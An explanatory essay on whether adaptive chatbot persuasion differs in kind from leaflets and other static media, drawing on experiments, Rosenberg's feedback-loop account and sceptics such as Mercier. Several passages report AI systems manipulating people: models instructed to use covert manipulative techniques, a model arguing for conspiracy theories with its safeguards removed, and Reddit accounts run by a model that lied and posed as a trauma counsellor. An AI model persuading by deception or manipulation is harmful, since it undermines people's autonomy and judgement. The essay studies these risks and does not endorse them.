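# Is adaptive conversational persuasion different in kind from static media influence?

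## Static, tailored and adaptive persuasion, and what a difference in kind would mean

Persuasion is communication that aims to change what a person believes or does. Researchers built the study of media effects, the influence of news, advertising and broadcasting on audiences, largely around messages that were finished before anyone saw them. A chatbot that runs on a large language model can argue with one person at a time and answer that person's objections as they come up. Researchers disagree about whether this is a new kind of influence or a cheaper form of an old one, partly because "personalised", "targeted" and "interactive" are often used interchangeably, though they mean different things.

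### From a leaflet to a conversation

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers who enter its centre, and a campaign wants a retired voter to support the charge. In the simplest case, the campaign prints one leaflet and delivers it to every home. The leaflet is a **static message**, meaning a text, image or video fixed before the person sees it.

Now suppose the leaflet focuses on free bus travel for pensioners, and the campaign uses a list of voters' ages to send it only to people over 65. The wording is the same, but fewer people receive it. This is **microtargeting**, which means choosing or writing a message for a narrow group or one person using data already held about them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) similarly describes targeting techniques as ways of using personal data to address a political advertisement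 only to a specific person or group, or to exclude them.

The campaign could go further and have a language model write a leaflet for this voter alone, based on her age, district and party. **Tailoring** means changing a message's content to fit the recipient's traits, views or situation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a web application that inserted people's demographic and political details into instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote each person a short political message on the spot. The messages were still static, because recipients could not reply to them.

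Health researchers also use the word "tailoring", though not always in the same way. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* notes that some definitions of personalisation cover little more than using a person's name or saying that the information is meant for them. Others require relevant content, such as arguments for eating fruit shown only to people who say they eat none. By the stricter definitions, a leaflet that adds a voter's name but leaves the argument unchanged is barely tailored.

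Tailoring can also happen once or repeatedly. *Systematic review of dynamically tailored eHealth interventions targeting physical activity* (Hietbrink, Lansink and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes **static tailoring**, which relies on a single assessment at the start, from **dynamic tailoring**, which keeps collecting information and adjusts the content, amount or timing of support. Many of the 61 health programmes in the review adjusted their messages to step counts or other activity data, at intervals from a minute to a month. Messages can therefore adapt to a person's behaviour for months without any conversation.

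In the last version of the example, the voter talks to a chatbot. She types that she drives to hospital twice a month and that the first bus leaves too late. The chatbot replies that the scheme exempts patients. She asks who pays for the exemption, and it answers that question. **Interactive persuasion** is persuasion in which the recipient can reply and gets an answer. **Adaptive persuasion** is the narrower case in which each new message depends on what the recipient has just said or shown. A scripted bot that thanks the voter and moves on to its next prepared argument is interactive but not adaptive.

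Many systems fall between the scripted bot and the free conversation. *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction* (Sundar, Bellur and colleagues) defines contingency as the degree to which a system's output depends on the user's latest and earlier inputs. A chat thread has more contingency than a page of frequently asked questions. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws a related contrast between a misinformation game and a language-model chatbot. The game's fixed decision tree limits the possible responses, whereas researchers give the chatbot a paragraph of instructions and cannot predict its individual replies.

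Chatbots differ from leaflets in more than their ability to adapt. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared a 200-word message, which most adults read in about a minute, with conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. People in the conversations therefore spent more time on the issue, probably saw more text, and had to pay enough attention to reply. They may also have felt that they were dealing with somebody, an impression researchers call social presence. Sundar and colleagues note that people respond socially to computers that use language and take on human roles. But social presence does not always help the persuader. When Wardle and colleagues read transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that other researchers had built to talk people out of conspiracy theories, they found participants who dismissed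 it as naive or gullible, much as they might dismiss a person. If a conversation persuades more than a leaflet, any of these differences could be the reason, and a campaign could reproduce some of them, such as length, in print.

### How experiments measure persuasion

Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments. Researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign them to talk to a chatbot, read a text or receive no persuasion, and ask for the rating again afterwards. The groups should be similar on average in age, politics and stubbornness, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the treatment. The **persuasive effect** is the average difference in opinion between people exposed to persuasion and a comparison group, usually in percentage points on that scale.

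Invented figures for the congestion charge show how the arithmetic works.

| Group | Average support before | Average support after | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 50 | 51 | (baseline) |
| Leaflet | 50 | 55 | 4 points |
| Chatbot | 50 | 57 | 6 points |

Support in the comparison group rose by a point without any persuasion, perhaps because of something in the news, so the leaflet's effect is 4 points rather than 5. The chatbot's effect is 6 points, which is 50% larger than the leaflet's, or two points more on a 100-point scale. An increase from 0.4 to 0.6 points, or from 20 to 30, would also be 50%, so a percentage means little without the points. Hackenburg and colleagues report one advantage of conversation over text as both 2.94 points and 41%.

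Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. Similarly, a voter who goes from 30 to 36 still opposes the charge. An average shift of six points could mean that everyone moved by six, or that 12 people in 100 moved by fifty and the rest didn't move.

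The size of an effect also depends on the comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their conversations with a group that had no persuasive conversation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave their comparison group static information cards chosen to favour one side. Their design measures the effect of conversation beyond that of one-sided reading, so a 5-point effect would be a stronger result for conversation than a 5-point effect measured against no persuasion.

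Isolating the effect of adaptation requires a more specific comparison, such as a **yoked control**, in which a participant receives material produced for somebody else. The content stays the same, but it is no longer fitted to the person receiving it. Hackenburg and Margetts used a similar design. They compared correctly targeted messages with no persuasion, an untargeted message, and messages tailored to attributes the reader did not have. If correct and false targeting work equally well, the fit has no effect. This method is harder to apply to conversations. A person who reads someone else's transcript loses both the fit and the chance to reply, and a chatbot that gave her answers meant for another person would soon stop making sense.

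Wardle and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a randomised trial is supposed to hold the treatment constant, but here it changes with every participant. One short prompt produced about 1.4 million words of DebunkBot's replies, and it is unclear whether the "intervention" was the prompt, the model, or the exchange that each person helped to create. Random assignment still shows the average effect of talking to a given chatbot instead of doing something else, but that average alone does not show what in the conversation changed people's minds.

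### Three tests for a difference in kind

People who argue about whether adaptive persuasion is "different in kind" often mean different things by the phrase. The question can be answered with three tests: whether adaptive persuasion has a much larger effect than static messages, whether it works through a different mechanism, and whether it overcomes the defences that protect people against static messages.

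On **size**, if a leaflet moves people by 4 points and a conversation moves them by 6, a campaign might get the same gain from a better leaflet. If the conversation moved them by 40, nobody could sensibly treat it as a leaflet in another form. Where to draw the line between those cases is a matter of judgement, but the variation among static messages can help. If good leaflets outperform poor ones by more than conversations outperform the average leaflet, then conversation is one effective format among several.

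A **mechanism** is the process by which a message changes someone's mind. One candidate is the quantity of information. **Claim density** is the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. If the chatbot wins because it gives the voter twenty claims where the leaflet had room for five, a longer leaflet might do as well. But a leaflet could match the chatbot only by luck if the chatbot wins by finding out that hospital trips are what hold her back and then addressing them. Sundar and colleagues describe another possibility, that people think harder about content when each message responds to one of their own. A canvasser can do all of this too, so a mechanism that print lacks may not be new to chatbots.

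The test of **defences** concerns what the voter and her society can do about a message once it arrives. A leaflet gives her time to think of objections and cannot answer them. A chatbot answers within seconds, although she can close the window. She can also compare a leaflet with other sources, which is harder to do with a chatbot's claims if the chatbot is where she normally checks things. Opponents can read a leaflet and publish a rebuttal, but usually nobody else sees her conversation with a chatbot. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that humans do not review the vast number of exchanges between people and such systems.

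Even before chatbots, it was hard to reply publicly to targeted messages, since opponents may never see a leaflet that goes only to selected pensioners. The European Union justifies its transparency rules partly by the need for open and fair political debate, and wants voters to know on whose behalf, how and why advertisers are targeting them. If public reply is what matters, the important break may come with microtargeting. Chatbot conversations also need not be private. Wardle and colleagues could examine DebunkBot's arguments because its creators had published the transcripts.

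A form of influence can meet one of these tests and fail another. One chatbot might persuade no better than a leaflet, and by the same means, but in conversations its opponents can't see. Another might have a far larger effect simply by supplying more facts, all of which can be checked. The remedies would also differ, because disclosure would help against the first chatbot but do little to reduce the effect of the second.

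### Persuasion and manipulation

The three tests don't cover whether the influence is legitimate. That needs a separate distinction, because either a leaflet or a chatbot can mislead people or give them honest reasons. **Manipulation** is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving reasons the person can assess.

El-Sayed and colleagues offer the most developed version of the distinction for AI systems. They separate persuasion from coercion and from exploitation of a person's circumstances, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. They define an AI output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is also likely to influence people, but it exploits cognitive biases and mental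 shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of her decision-making. The chatbot may move the voter's rating by the same amount whether it tells her about a real hospital exemption, which is rational persuasion, or invents the exemption, which is manipulation.

They also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy even when the result is good for her. Rational persuasion does not harm autonomy, but it can still have a harmful outcome. For example, someone may follow good advice to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

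Tailoring a message to a person can serve either rational persuasion or manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation, and argue that offering reasons relevant to the listener can be part of persuading well. But personalisation also makes manipulation more effective, as when a system frightens someone identified as anxious. They concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Campaign material raises a similar difficulty, since a leaflet or a chatbot can present only true statements and leave out all the evidence against its position.

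Openness about the aim also matters, although philosophers dispute whether manipulation must be covert. In **overt persuasion**, the persuader openly tries to change a person's mind, so she can be on her guard. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their models a covert goal. In one condition they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they omitted those instructions and told it not to deceive. They counted manipulative cues in the model's messages separately from changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, because good arguments can also change beliefs.

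## The case that adaptive conversation is a new kind of influence

A chatbot can respond to the objections a person actually raises, whereas a leaflet writer has to guess them in advance. In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023) bases a general account of conversational AI on that difference. He thinks conversational AI threatens epistemic agency, a person's control over her own beliefs, in a way that mass media never could.

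### Conversation as a feedback loop

Rosenberg borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a target. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the thermometer shows 17, and the measuring continues until the house reaches 20. In Rosenberg's account, a person takes the place of the house, and a sponsor, such as a company or a government, sets the target, which is something for her to believe or do. Her replies serve as the thermometer readings, and the AI system uses them to choose each message. The gap between her position and the sponsor's target is her remaining resistance. Rosenberg lists four steps: try to influence the person, sense her reaction, adjust the tactics, and repeat.

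Suppose the campaign for the congestion charge wants the retired voter to sign a petition. The chatbot begins by arguing that the charge would make the air cleaner. She replies that she has nothing against clean air, but her sister drives in to see her every Sunday. More facts about air quality would not help now, so the chatbot tells her that the charge applies only from Monday to Saturday. She answers that councils always extend these things. Her objection is now distrust of the council rather than the cost, so the chatbot explains that any extension would need a fresh vote.

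| Step | Chatbot | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Set a target | Her signature | Her signature |
| Send a message | Cleaner air | Cleaner air |
| Sense her reaction | She accepts the point but worries about Sundays | Impossible |
| Estimate what resistance remains | Her sister's costs, then distrust of the council | The writer guesses before printing |
| Choose the next message | Sunday exemption, then the rule on extensions | Impossible |
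| Repeat | Until she signs or leaves | The same text at every reading |

A leaflet campaign can also learn from its readers by surveying them, finding that many worry about weekends, and printing a second edition. But this takes weeks and adapts the message to the whole electorate, while the chatbot adapts to one person in minutes. The campaign could also print answers to twenty likely objections, though the voter would have to find hers among them.

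The comparison with a thermostat overstates how much control a chatbot has. Heat reliably warms a room, and a thermometer measures the warmth directly, whereas a chatbot has only the voter's words to go on. "Fair enough" may mean that she agrees or that she wants to end the conversation. Rosenberg expects cameras and microphones to provide the missing information by picking up tone of voice, facial expression and pupil size. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a hypothetical man in a café whose smart glasses add a simulated couple at the next table, chatting about their new car. When he seems interested in the engine, they talk about performance, and when his attention drifts, they drop the subject of the sound system. He never speaks, so on this account the feedback loop doesn't require a conversation.

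Rosenberg reasons from engineering and reports no experiment, but his account is testable. If the loop persuades people, breaking it should weaken the effect. A chatbot that gives the voter the same number of facts in a fixed order, whatever she types, should persuade her less than one that responds to her. People should also shift most after the chatbot answers one of their own objections, which experiments on real-time adaptation can check.

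### What a salesperson cannot do

Rosenberg concedes that people ordinarily call his four steps "a conversation" and that salespeople use them every day, but he argues that AI systems will use them better. These systems could detect facial expressions too brief for a human to notice, train on sales tactics and psychology, and keep records of what has worked on each customer. In 2026 he grouped such advantages into seven "asymmetries", covering personal data, emotion, memory, information, strategy, intelligence and authority.

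Most of these are differences of degree, since some salespeople are also well informed and have good memories. One comes closer to a difference in kind, because it lets the seller size up the customer without her being able to do the same. She can study a human salesperson's face, hear hesitation in his voice and get to know him over several visits. She can't learn anything this way from a simulated face, because its designers choose whatever expression sells best, and the same company can use a different face tomorrow.

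Evidence from text conversations only partly supports the claim that AI systems are more persuasive in conversation than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions. The chatbots moved people's views on British policy by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters on the system that had beaten them, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. When they limited a chatbot to human speed and to messages of about 50 words, instead of its usual length of roughly 294, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

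The chatbots' advantage therefore came from writing more, and faster. That fits Rosenberg's warning that an AI agent could overwhelm people with facts they have no time to check, but not his prediction that AI will be better than humans at judging people. These chatbots, however, had no camera or microphone. The debaters and the slowed-down chatbot could both answer objections, so comparing them cannot show how much answering objections mattered.

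### Hypernudging and hidden influence

Influence can also adapt without making any argument. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, starts from the nudge, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define as a feature of a setting that predictably changes people's choices without forbidding any options or significantly changing the incentives. A cafeteria manager might, for instance, put the fruit in front of the cake. Most nudges are as static as a leaflet. For example, a speed hump slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car. Google Maps, by contrast, works out a new route whenever a driver ignores its advice.

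Yeung calls these adjustable, data-driven nudges "hypernudges" and describes three flows of information that keep them up to date. The system changes what a person sees as her behaviour and surroundings change. It sends data about her to its operator, who can store it and use it for other purposes. It also adjusts what she sees based on trends across all users.

Her examples are search rankings and Facebook's news feed, so if adaptation makes influence new in kind, the change began with those rather than with conversation, and chatbots have extended it. Chatbots can hypernudge too. When the voter asks how to get to hospital on Tuesday, a chatbot working for the campaign might list three buses and mention driving last, without making any argument she could object to.

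A shopping experiment suggests that arranging the options influences choices much less than arguing for one of them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers randomly marked one product in five as sponsored, so a shopper choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. Shoppers who used a search page did so 22.4% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot that displayed the sponsored products without promoting them made little difference. The figure was about 27%, and the gap could easily be chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, the figure rose to about 61%. But that chatbot could both argue and adapt to the shopper, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

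Another argument concerns whether the person knows she is being influenced. Philosophers who think manipulation must be covert argue that someone who does not notice it acts on somebody else's reasons and takes them for her own. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models.

Adaptive systems make influence harder to spot. Anyone who picks up a leaflet can guess why somebody printed it. But even if nobody has lied to her, a voter talking to a chatbot may not realise that it mentioned Sundays only because she had, or that a sponsor chose its conclusion before she typed a word.

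The shopping chatbot was more persuasive when its aim was disclosed than when it was told to conceal it. Shoppers chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time even when the products carried a "Sponsored" label and a briefing had warned that the system would promote some of them. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its aim, the figure fell to 40.7%, presumably because it had to sell less hard. This result runs against the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark, quoted by Yeung, that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". If hiddenness also made persuasion stronger, telling people about it should have sharply reduced the effect.

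Warnings may work better when they are given at the time of the manipulation. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of persuasive AI avatars, cites research in which people seldom noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less when warned at the time. On this evidence, hiddenness is a good reason to object to an influence but does not explain its strength well.

### Private conversations, each with its own text

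Several other arguments would hold even if answering objections did nothing to persuade people. The simplest is that the conversations are private, so opponents cannot rebut a claim they never see.

A conversation with a canvasser on the doorstep is just as private as one with a chatbot. But a campaign that sends out a thousand canvassers has a thousand people who know what they were told to say, and some of them will tell others. If it uses a chatbot instead, it may need only the few people who wrote the chatbot's instructions.

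If privacy protects false claims, they should last longer in chats than in advertisements that rivals can read, and they should last less time if the transcripts are published. None of this depends on adaptation, since targeted leaflets are hard to rebut too.

Another argument is that no two people receive the same words. Rosenberg points out that people standing side by side in smart glasses could see different promotions. He describes a short film, *Privacy Lost* (2023), in which a husband, wife and son at one restaurant table each see a different waiter, designed to sell to them. A campaign could assure drivers that the exemptions are generous and cyclists that they are few. A leaked transcript would be of limited use to critics because it would show only what one voter heard.

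Reading the transcripts would settle how much this matters. If a chatbot makes different or contradictory claims to different people, a public rebuttal of any one claim will reach few of the people who were told it. If it gives nearly everyone the same half-dozen facts, opponents can answer them in a newspaper. The variety comes from machine writing but does not require conversation, because a language model can also write a separate leaflet for every household.

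### Persuaders that do not tire

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, collect reasons why AI persuasion could differ from human persuasion. One is that a chatbot can keep going for as long as the other person does, while most human persuaders give up on people who wear them out. They cite Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft's Asian arm originally created and whose designers optimised it for long conversations. According to an in-house study, its sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

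Staying in a conversation does not necessarily change someone's mind, though. In the experiment with the debaters, the unrestricted chatbot and the slowed-down one held conversations of almost equal length, at 6.5 and 6.4 turns, yet the unrestricted one moved people 4.2 points further. No conversation ran beyond ten turns, so the experiment could not show whether stubborn people eventually give way. A chatbot's stamina would matter only if its effect kept growing past the point where a human persuader would have left.

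The argument from scale is stronger. The median conversation in that experiment lasted 14 minutes. A canvasser talking for eight hours a day without a break could complete about 34 conversations of that length, so a thousand canvassers would need a month to talk to a million voters. An operator with enough computing power could run all one million conversations in an afternoon.

Campaigns have always had to choose between broadcasting to millions of people they cannot answer and canvassing the few they can talk to in person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* about microtargeting, which was limited by the labour of profiling people and writing for each of them, and by the lack of any dialogue. Language models may remove both limits. This is probably the most defensible version of the claim to novelty, since it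 requires only the combination of reach and responsiveness to be new.

Burtell and Woodside add that ideas usually spread from person to person, which takes time. A system that spoke directly to millions could change mass opinion before political institutions adjusted.

Scale also raises the question of who controls the persuader. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) rejects the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that AI will be significantly more persuasive than humans, but still worries that a few powerful actors could dominate the arguments available to a society. Persuasive systems are easy to deploy widely once built, but few can afford to build them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues similarly fear that contests of persuasion will go to whoever has the best AI instead of the better case. McKenna's worry would hold even if each conversation were no more persuasive than a leaflet,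 so it is more about power than about a new kind of influence, and critics of television networks and social media companies have long raised it too.

For scale to matter, people would have to talk to these systems in large numbers and by choice. If they did, users of one system should drift together towards the views its operator prefers, and faster than users of another system. In their 2025 study of conversational AI, Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would choose to talk to these systems in this way, because the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best in their experiments may be hard to sustain with people who haven't been recruited for a survey.

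### The persuader as adviser

People expect a campaign leaflet to take sides, but they may not expect it of an assistant that has just helped them with a tax form. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual romantic partner that asks a user what he thought of a televised debate, then gently casts doubt on one of the candidates. They also note that American regulators ignore advertising boasts such as "the best product ever" because customers discount them. Customers might take the same claim more seriously from an assistant they trust.

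*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) extends the argument beyond single conversations. As people rely on AI agents to find and process information, the agents become intermediaries between them and the world, and people may gradually lose the ability to judge things for themselves. Rosenberg fears that people will defer to assistants that seem smarter than them.

People could also distrust chatbots. Burtell and Woodside point out that a chatbot has no body language and has never eaten at the restaurant it recommends, and that many people distrust new technology and the companies behind it.

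To test the argument, researchers could give people identical advice from an assistant they have used for months, from an unfamiliar chatbot and from one that a campaign openly runs. If the argument is right, the familiar assistant should persuade people most, and they should check its claims least. Most experiments would miss this effect because they offer only a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. People can also have this kind of trust in a source that doesn't adapt, such as a leaflet from their family doctor, but a system that remembers someone's problems and answers her questions may gain that trust more easily.

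### Learning what works

A persuader can also improve from one conversation to the next. Rosenberg expects platforms to record whether facts, emotional appeals or playing on insecurities works best on each user. The user may learn nothing about the persuader, because one company could be behind what seem to her to be several different characters.

An AI system can also learn from its conversations with other people. Burtell and Woodside compare a doctor, who may see a patient every few months, with an AI system that encourages exercise as often as is useful and adjusts its advice based on every other patient it has dealt with. Such a system could also draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade, much as a politician might choose the best speech from a team of speechwriters.

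If a chatbot's record of a person helps it persuade them, it should be more persuasive in their tenth conversation than in their first, and it should lose that improvement when its operator deletes the record. If what a system learns from some people also works on others, a system trained on the results of earlier conversations should persuade strangers better than the same system without that training.

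Either form of learning needs a measure of success. Shops can measure sales and charities can measure donations, but campaigns can rarely tell whether a belief has changed, so the argument is more convincing for commerce and fundraising than for public opinion. This learning also happens outside conversation. Advertisers compare versions of an advertisement, and health programmes adjust their messages to a person's step count. Conversation adds a better record of failure because people can explain why a message did not work, as a voter does when she types that her sister visits on Sundays. A campaign whose leaflet is thrown away knows, at most, that the leaflet did not work.

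## The case that it is familiar persuasion made cheaper

People who see chatbots as a cheaper form of old persuasion think their likeness to human persuaders matters more than their difference from leaflets. They argue that chatbots change minds by giving reasons, as people do, and that salespeople, canvassers and preachers have always fitted their reasons to the listener. A canvasser also hears why an argument failed and can try a better one at the next house. They add that listeners know how to resist persuasion and that rivals can use chatbots of their own. On this view, only the lower price is new, and it helps a persuader little if people don't want to listen.

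### Persuasion by giving reasons

The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* (December 2025) responds to two large experiments in which chatbots discussed politics with members of the public. The chatbots relied mainly on evidence and argument, which Stafford took as good news. A machine might find "Words of Power" that could unlock a citizen's mind, if any existed, but the experiments turned up none. He therefore sees persuasive language models as "a continuation of the history of human persuasion, not a disjuncture".

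Stafford compares chatbots to books, which persuade people because they contain facts and arguments. People have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, but that has not let them convince everyone of whatever they like. He expects users to stop trusting chatbots that lie, and the side whose case best fits the facts to keep an advantage.

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites an experiment that gives him some support. A chatbot reduced people's belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as MK Ultra, a covert CIA programme.

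Later experiments make the advantage of truth look much smaller. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. With the model's safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. People who heard the case for a conspiracy also gained more trust in AI than those who heard the case against, so lying does not reduce a chatbot's credibility until somebody exposes the lie.

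Truth still had some advantages. Among people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory, 16% lowered their belief by 40 points or more, while only 8% of those who heard the case for it raised theirs that much. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. When the researchers revealed the deception and had a chatbot rebut each false claim, belief dropped below its starting level. But the researchers knew what the first chatbot had said, and outsiders usually would not.

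These results weaken Stafford's reassurance more than his claim of continuity. A dishonest book can mislead people too, and by the same means.

### Persuaders have always adapted

People persuaded each other by talking long before print, and they adjusted to their listeners as they went. A preacher who sees the congregation yawning moves on to a story. A door-to-door salesman who notices toys in the hall talks about safety, and a canvasser who hears about hospital trips mentions the exemption for patients. All three use Rosenberg's feedback loop. On this view, chatbots return persuasion to its older form after a few centuries of print and broadcasting.

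The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* argues that many strategies work only after they have been refined through long practice on a particular type of person. No preacher or salesman gets enough of that practice, but an AI system that learns from all its conversations might.

Organisations partly make up for this by pooling their experience. A new recruit to a sales team gets a script that reflects thousands of earlier calls. Chatbots also have not yet shown that they know strategies people lack, since they beat the elite debaters by writing more and faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, also found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. However, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that the donations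 were fractions of a pound, so the result may not carry over to larger gifts.

### Listeners who are hard to fool

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at France's national research centre, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people are much less gullible than commonly feared. He argues from evolution that communication lasts only if both speakers and listeners gain from it, because listeners who lost by it would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust each other, and they generally ignore someone who points to help them find something. Humans can safely learn so much from others because they check what they hear.

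Mercier calls the way people check claims "open vigilance". They compare a claim with what they already know, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the source is competent and means well. When they can't check a claim, they can keep the opinion they have. So if convincing fakes were everywhere and no trustworthy newspapers remained, Mercier would expect people to become stubborn and indifferent rather than easy to lead.

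Simon and Altay cite a review of research on more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, who were good at spotting false news and erred mainly by doubting true news. They also use romantic partners to test the fear that AI companions will transform people's politics. Partners talk for years, remember a lot about each other and trust each other deeply. Yet couples share political views mainly because people choose partners who already agree with them, and there is little evidence that partners persuade each other to adopt new views. If a spouse can't change someone's politics, a chatbot may struggle to do so too. The comparison is imperfect, since few people set out to change their spouse's politics.

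People may also be less vigilant with a chatbot than with a person. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in persuading something that could not change its mind. But few people care deeply about when to exercise, and participants might argue harder over a political belief.

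The best argument for the other side comes from Mercier's account. He thinks people are stubborn towards the media partly because they cannot exchange arguments with whoever is trying to convince them. He finds them mostly rational and willing to change their minds when they talk with friends, family and colleagues, where such an exchange is possible. A chatbot may therefore reach people in the setting where they are most open. Mercier assumes that the philosopher Peter Singer would be "way more persuasive" if he could talk to every reader, since he could answer objections that his books leave out. He doubted that this could be done at scale. A chatbot removes the limit on Singer's time, but readers' time is still limited.

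### Getting anyone to listen

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting people's attention is harder. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by 6 points on the congestion charge. If only 17 voters in 1,000 answer its messages, average opinion across all 1,000 moves by about a tenth of a point.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) asks why AI persuasion has left so little trace in public life, even though the technology beats expert persuaders in experiments and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He reports that one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to canvass by text message, and only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded.

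Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli argues that if these had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Covert foreign operations seem to have fared no better. OpenAI's first report on operations using its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many operations have used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

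His explanation is that the experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer to pay attention to long, detailed messages, whereas a canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door. Participants also probably don't hold their views very strongly, and they trust the chatbot by default.

Most of this evidence concerns static messages, however. Advertisements can't answer objections, so their failure is weak evidence about conversation. Republicans might also have done worse without them. The text-message campaign is a closer comparison. Its response rate was low, but 10–20% of those who responded stayed for an hour or more. For every million voters targeted, that would be 1,700 to 3,400 people spending at least an hour with a chatbot, which few campaigns could match with volunteers. The response rate doesn't measure whether any of them changed their minds.

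Linch also trusts the apparent lack of real-world influence more than the experiments, but describes a case in which a controlled test seems to have understated what a model could do. Paid raters judged GPT-4o's arguments better than those of about 78% of users on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for debating opinions. When researchers from Zurich secretly used the same model to run accounts there, the accounts changed minds at a higher rate than about 98% of users. They did so partly by lying, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. But people post on that forum to invite counterarguments, so the researchers didn't have to compete for attention.

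Simon and Altay think that if a company whose assistant people already use every day tried to manipulate voters, all but the subtlest attempts would come to light and provoke a backlash from the public and regulators. But a careful company would choose the subtlest attempts, which their argument doesn't cover.

### Rivals with the same tools

The campaigns for and against the congestion charge can both use chatbots. Stafford argues that anyone a chatbot persuades in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election. The experiences that led to their original belief will also keep influencing them. Mercier adds that honest people benefit from the same tools, since a journalist can use a language model to make an accurate story more engaging. Cheap chatbots might even help the weaker side, because a residents' group that can't afford canvassers may be able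 to afford a chatbot.

This only protects the voter if she hears from both sides. Leaflets from both sides can reach the same voter, but someone who relies on one assistant may never consult another. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a more extreme case, in which a powerful AI system influences a person, her close allies and almost everything she sees on social media. It also questions whether the truth would win if AI systems debated each other, since it is unclear how well such debates work.

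That scenario involves far more than a campaign's chatbot. In an ordinary election, the balance of influence would depend on which side had more money and which assistants people already used, much as it has depended on who owned the newspapers.

### Earlier alarms about new media

People have often overestimated the danger of a new medium. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) finds similar alarms about novels, radio and smartphones. In the 1930s, parents worried about children becoming addicted to the radio. Orben argues that the research these alarms prompt is often inefficient and ineffective. More recently, many people believed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used targeted advertisements to sway the 2016 American election and the Brexit referendum. Simon and Altay conclude that such targeting has small effects at best.

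They also suggest that these fears spread so easily because people tend to think others are more susceptible to media than they are. Even someone who feels immune to propaganda may therefore worry about its effect on everyone else.

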